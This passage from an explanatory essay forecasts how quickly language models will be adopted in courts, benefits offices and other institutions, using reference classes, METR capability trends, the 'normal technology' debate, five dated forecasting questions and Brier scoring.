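The weak point is the ratio of three, which nobody has measured. A true ratio of 1.5 would make the answer 43%, and a ratio of six would make it 75%.

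Suppose a second feature, a written policy, was also three times as common among survivors as among failures. Multiplying again gives odds of 9 to 2, or 82%, but this is correct only if the two features are unrelated among the survivors and also among the failures. In practice, large agencies tend to have both. If the features always occurred together, the second would add no information, and the probability would stay at 60%.

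### Changing the reference class

Tax preparation software and electronic discovery software may be better comparisons than Gill's systems. Tax preparation software also applies law for people who need an answer. Electronic discovery software, which finds the documents a party must hand over in a lawsuit, is closer to language models in some ways. It processes ordinary text, its later versions learn from examples, and a lawyer is responsible for the result. A federal court in New York first approved the use of these later versions in 2012.

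Survival rates like Gill's are hard to find for either kind of program, so the table uses invented rates, marked with an asterisk. The table applies the same threefold adjustment to each class.

| Reference class | Survive five years | Odds | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| University prototypes | 10%* | 1 to 9 | 25% |
| Commercial expert systems | 33% | 1 to 2 | 60% |
| Electronic discovery software | 60%* | 3 to 2 | 82% |
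| Tax preparation software | 80%* | 4 to 1 | 92% |

The choice of reference class changes the forecast from 25% to 92%, a much larger difference than any plausible change to the ratio would make. The 92% is also too high. Everyone who uses tax software has to file a return, so the 80% base rate already reflects a compelling reason to use the program, and adjusting for that reason counts it twice. Without the adjustment, the forecast is 80%.

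Tax software is also a problematic reference class because people think of it because it succeeded. A forecaster in 1985 would have had no reason to pick it over sentencing software. Forecasters can guard against this by choosing several classes before looking up their rates. Giving half the weight to Gill's systems (60%), a quarter to tax software (80%) and a quarter to university prototypes (25%) produces a forecast of about 56%. The weights are a matter of judgement, but other people can see and dispute them.

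### The case that the old pattern will recur

The main causes of disuse in Gill's study were managerial, and a more capable program does not directly solve those problems. An agency that uses a language model still needs somebody to keep its test cases up to date. That person can resign, and the agency's next director may have other priorities.

The present also looks like 1987 in some respects. Many organisations are running pilots, suppliers publish most of the figures on savings, and the best-known examples are ones that somebody wanted to publicise. On this view, a sensible forecaster starts at one third and moves far from it only with good evidence.

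The main weakness of this case is that each of Gill's systems did one job, and often only its builders understood it. An office that subscribes to a general model can replace the employee who set it up, because thousands of other people know how to use it. Lawyers can also start using a model without asking for a budget, so there may be no project to cancel.

### The case that ability and speed break the pattern

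An expert system gained new abilities only when someone paid to add them. Language models improve much faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

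The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of about 2.3.

If this continues, a pilot that failed in 2026 is weak evidence about a model released in 2028. The obstacles that INPUT listed in 1985 have also shrunk. A company then needed a scarce knowledge engineer, software that could cost $80,000, and a $30,000 workstation for each user. Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic, which makes Claude, were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to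 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research.

Forecasters have also underestimated progress recently. A METR researcher published predictions on 14 January 2026 about that year's progress in software engineering. A month later, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) conceded that those predictions already looked much too conservative. Lowering every forecast because of what happened in the 1980s would have made that error worse.

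It is less clear how much of this ability carries over to a benefits office. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

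Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the trend implied that models could complete 26.7-hour tasks four times out of five. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough, because Naam had to convert scores from another index into time horizons, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the gap is a tenth of what Naam estimates, a forecaster should not read a METR horizon as the length of a case file that a model can handle alone.

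The METR trend is strong evidence about work with checkable answers, such as computing a tax or finding whether a ship came within 12 nautical miles of a coast. It is much weaker evidence about judgments such as whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth.

### The case that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, deciding to adopt a product, and diffusion, the wider process by which organisations and laws adapt to it. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applies the distinction to law. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is a product, and diffusion means persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and a better model removes only the limit on invention.

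The evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" is strongest for decisions about individuals. The paper draws on a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, and none used the kind of neural network behind language models. The paper argues that safety is a major reason, because errors in complicated models are hard to find in advance. A hospital program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. The paper also points out that factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because they first had to change their layout and the way people worked.

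On this view, adoption can eventually be large, and it can be quite sudden when a rule or a budget changes. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude "superintelligent" AI from their scenario because they consider the idea incoherent as usually presented. Their scenario will therefore offer little reassurance to readers who expect such systems soon. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about where progress happens. In the rival scenario *AI 2027*, a laboratory develops superintelligent AI in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated use in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption seems safer for courts and benefits, at least for delegated decisions, because a laboratory cannot give itself the authority to make decisions such as refusing a pension.

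Government institutions sometimes adopt systems quickly, though. Australia took Robodebt from a Cabinet proposal to hundreds of thousands of debt demands within a few years. Institutions move quickly when they expect to save money and the people affected can't easily object.

### Where the views disagree

All three views allow for more private use by professionals, so a rise in the number of judges who have tried a chatbot would not help decide between them. They differ more on what happens after a much better model comes out. If adoption depends mainly on ability, use should rise within months in most offices that can afford the model, including for delegated decisions. If it depends mainly on institutions, offices with the same models should differ widely according to their laws and budgets, and delegation should follow changes in the rules. If the old pattern recurs, many of today's systems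 should be gone by 2031, including ones that work.

Questions that test these differences have to be about use. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a forecasting question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but a yes would reveal little about whether AI can replace professionals, because exams leave out most of what professionals do. These five questions avoid exams:

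1. **Veterans' claims.** Will the United States Department of Veterans Affairs, its inspector general or Congress's audit office state, in a document published by 31 December 2028, that a language model proposes decisions or ratings in disability claims outside a pilot? If no document says so, the answer is no.
2. **Judges.** Will a survey of a random sample of American federal judges, with at least 100 replies and published by 31 December 2028, find that half or more use AI tools in judicial work every week? The figure in December 2025 was 22.4%. If nobody publishes such a survey, the question is void.
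3. **Arbitration.** Will the American Arbitration Association announce by 31 December 2027 that its AI arbitrator has led to at least 100 awards? Silence counts as no, since the association would want to advertise the number.
4. **Prescriptions.** On 31 December 2028, will at least five American states allow software to issue a patient's first prescription for a drug without a clinician approving it beforehand? Pilots count, and published laws or agreements with regulators settle the answer.
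5. **Asylum summaries.** Will Britain's Home Office confirm during 2031 that caseworkers routinely use a language model to summarise asylum interviews? A new supplier or model makes no difference. Anyone can request the information under freedom of information law, and if the Home Office does not confirm it, the answer is no.

The probabilities below are invented, but they show roughly how a supporter of each view might answer.

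| Question | Old pattern recurs | Ability breaks it | Institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' claims | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Judges | 35% | 85% | 60% |
| Arbitration | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Prescriptions | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Asylum summaries | 35% | 90% | 75% |

### Grading the answers

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts given as probabilities. The score for each question is the squared difference between the probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's score is the average over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

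A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a forecast of 95% for something that never happens scores 0.90.

If the answers are yes for judges and asylum summaries and no for the other three questions, the supporter of institutions scores 0.09, the supporter of the old pattern 0.18, and the supporter of ability 0.26. The last score is slightly worse than answering 50% throughout would earn. If all five answers are yes, the supporter of ability scores best, at 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the supporter of institutions and 0.62 for the supporter of the old pattern.

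The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event has probability p but states q should expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Harmon's sales forecasts can't receive a Brier score because they were single numbers without probabilities.

Five questions are too few to settle the argument. A good forecaster who says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time has a long-run score of 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Over five questions, luck typically moves the score by about 0.08 either way. It would take more than 80 independent questions for the gap to reach twice the typical effect of luck. Asking the same question about many institutions is a practical way to get that many. For example, forecasters could predict whether each American state's unemployment agency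 will use a language model to draft decisions by a given date. The answers would not be fully independent, because states copy one another and buy from the same suppliers, so even 50 states would count as fewer than 50 questions.
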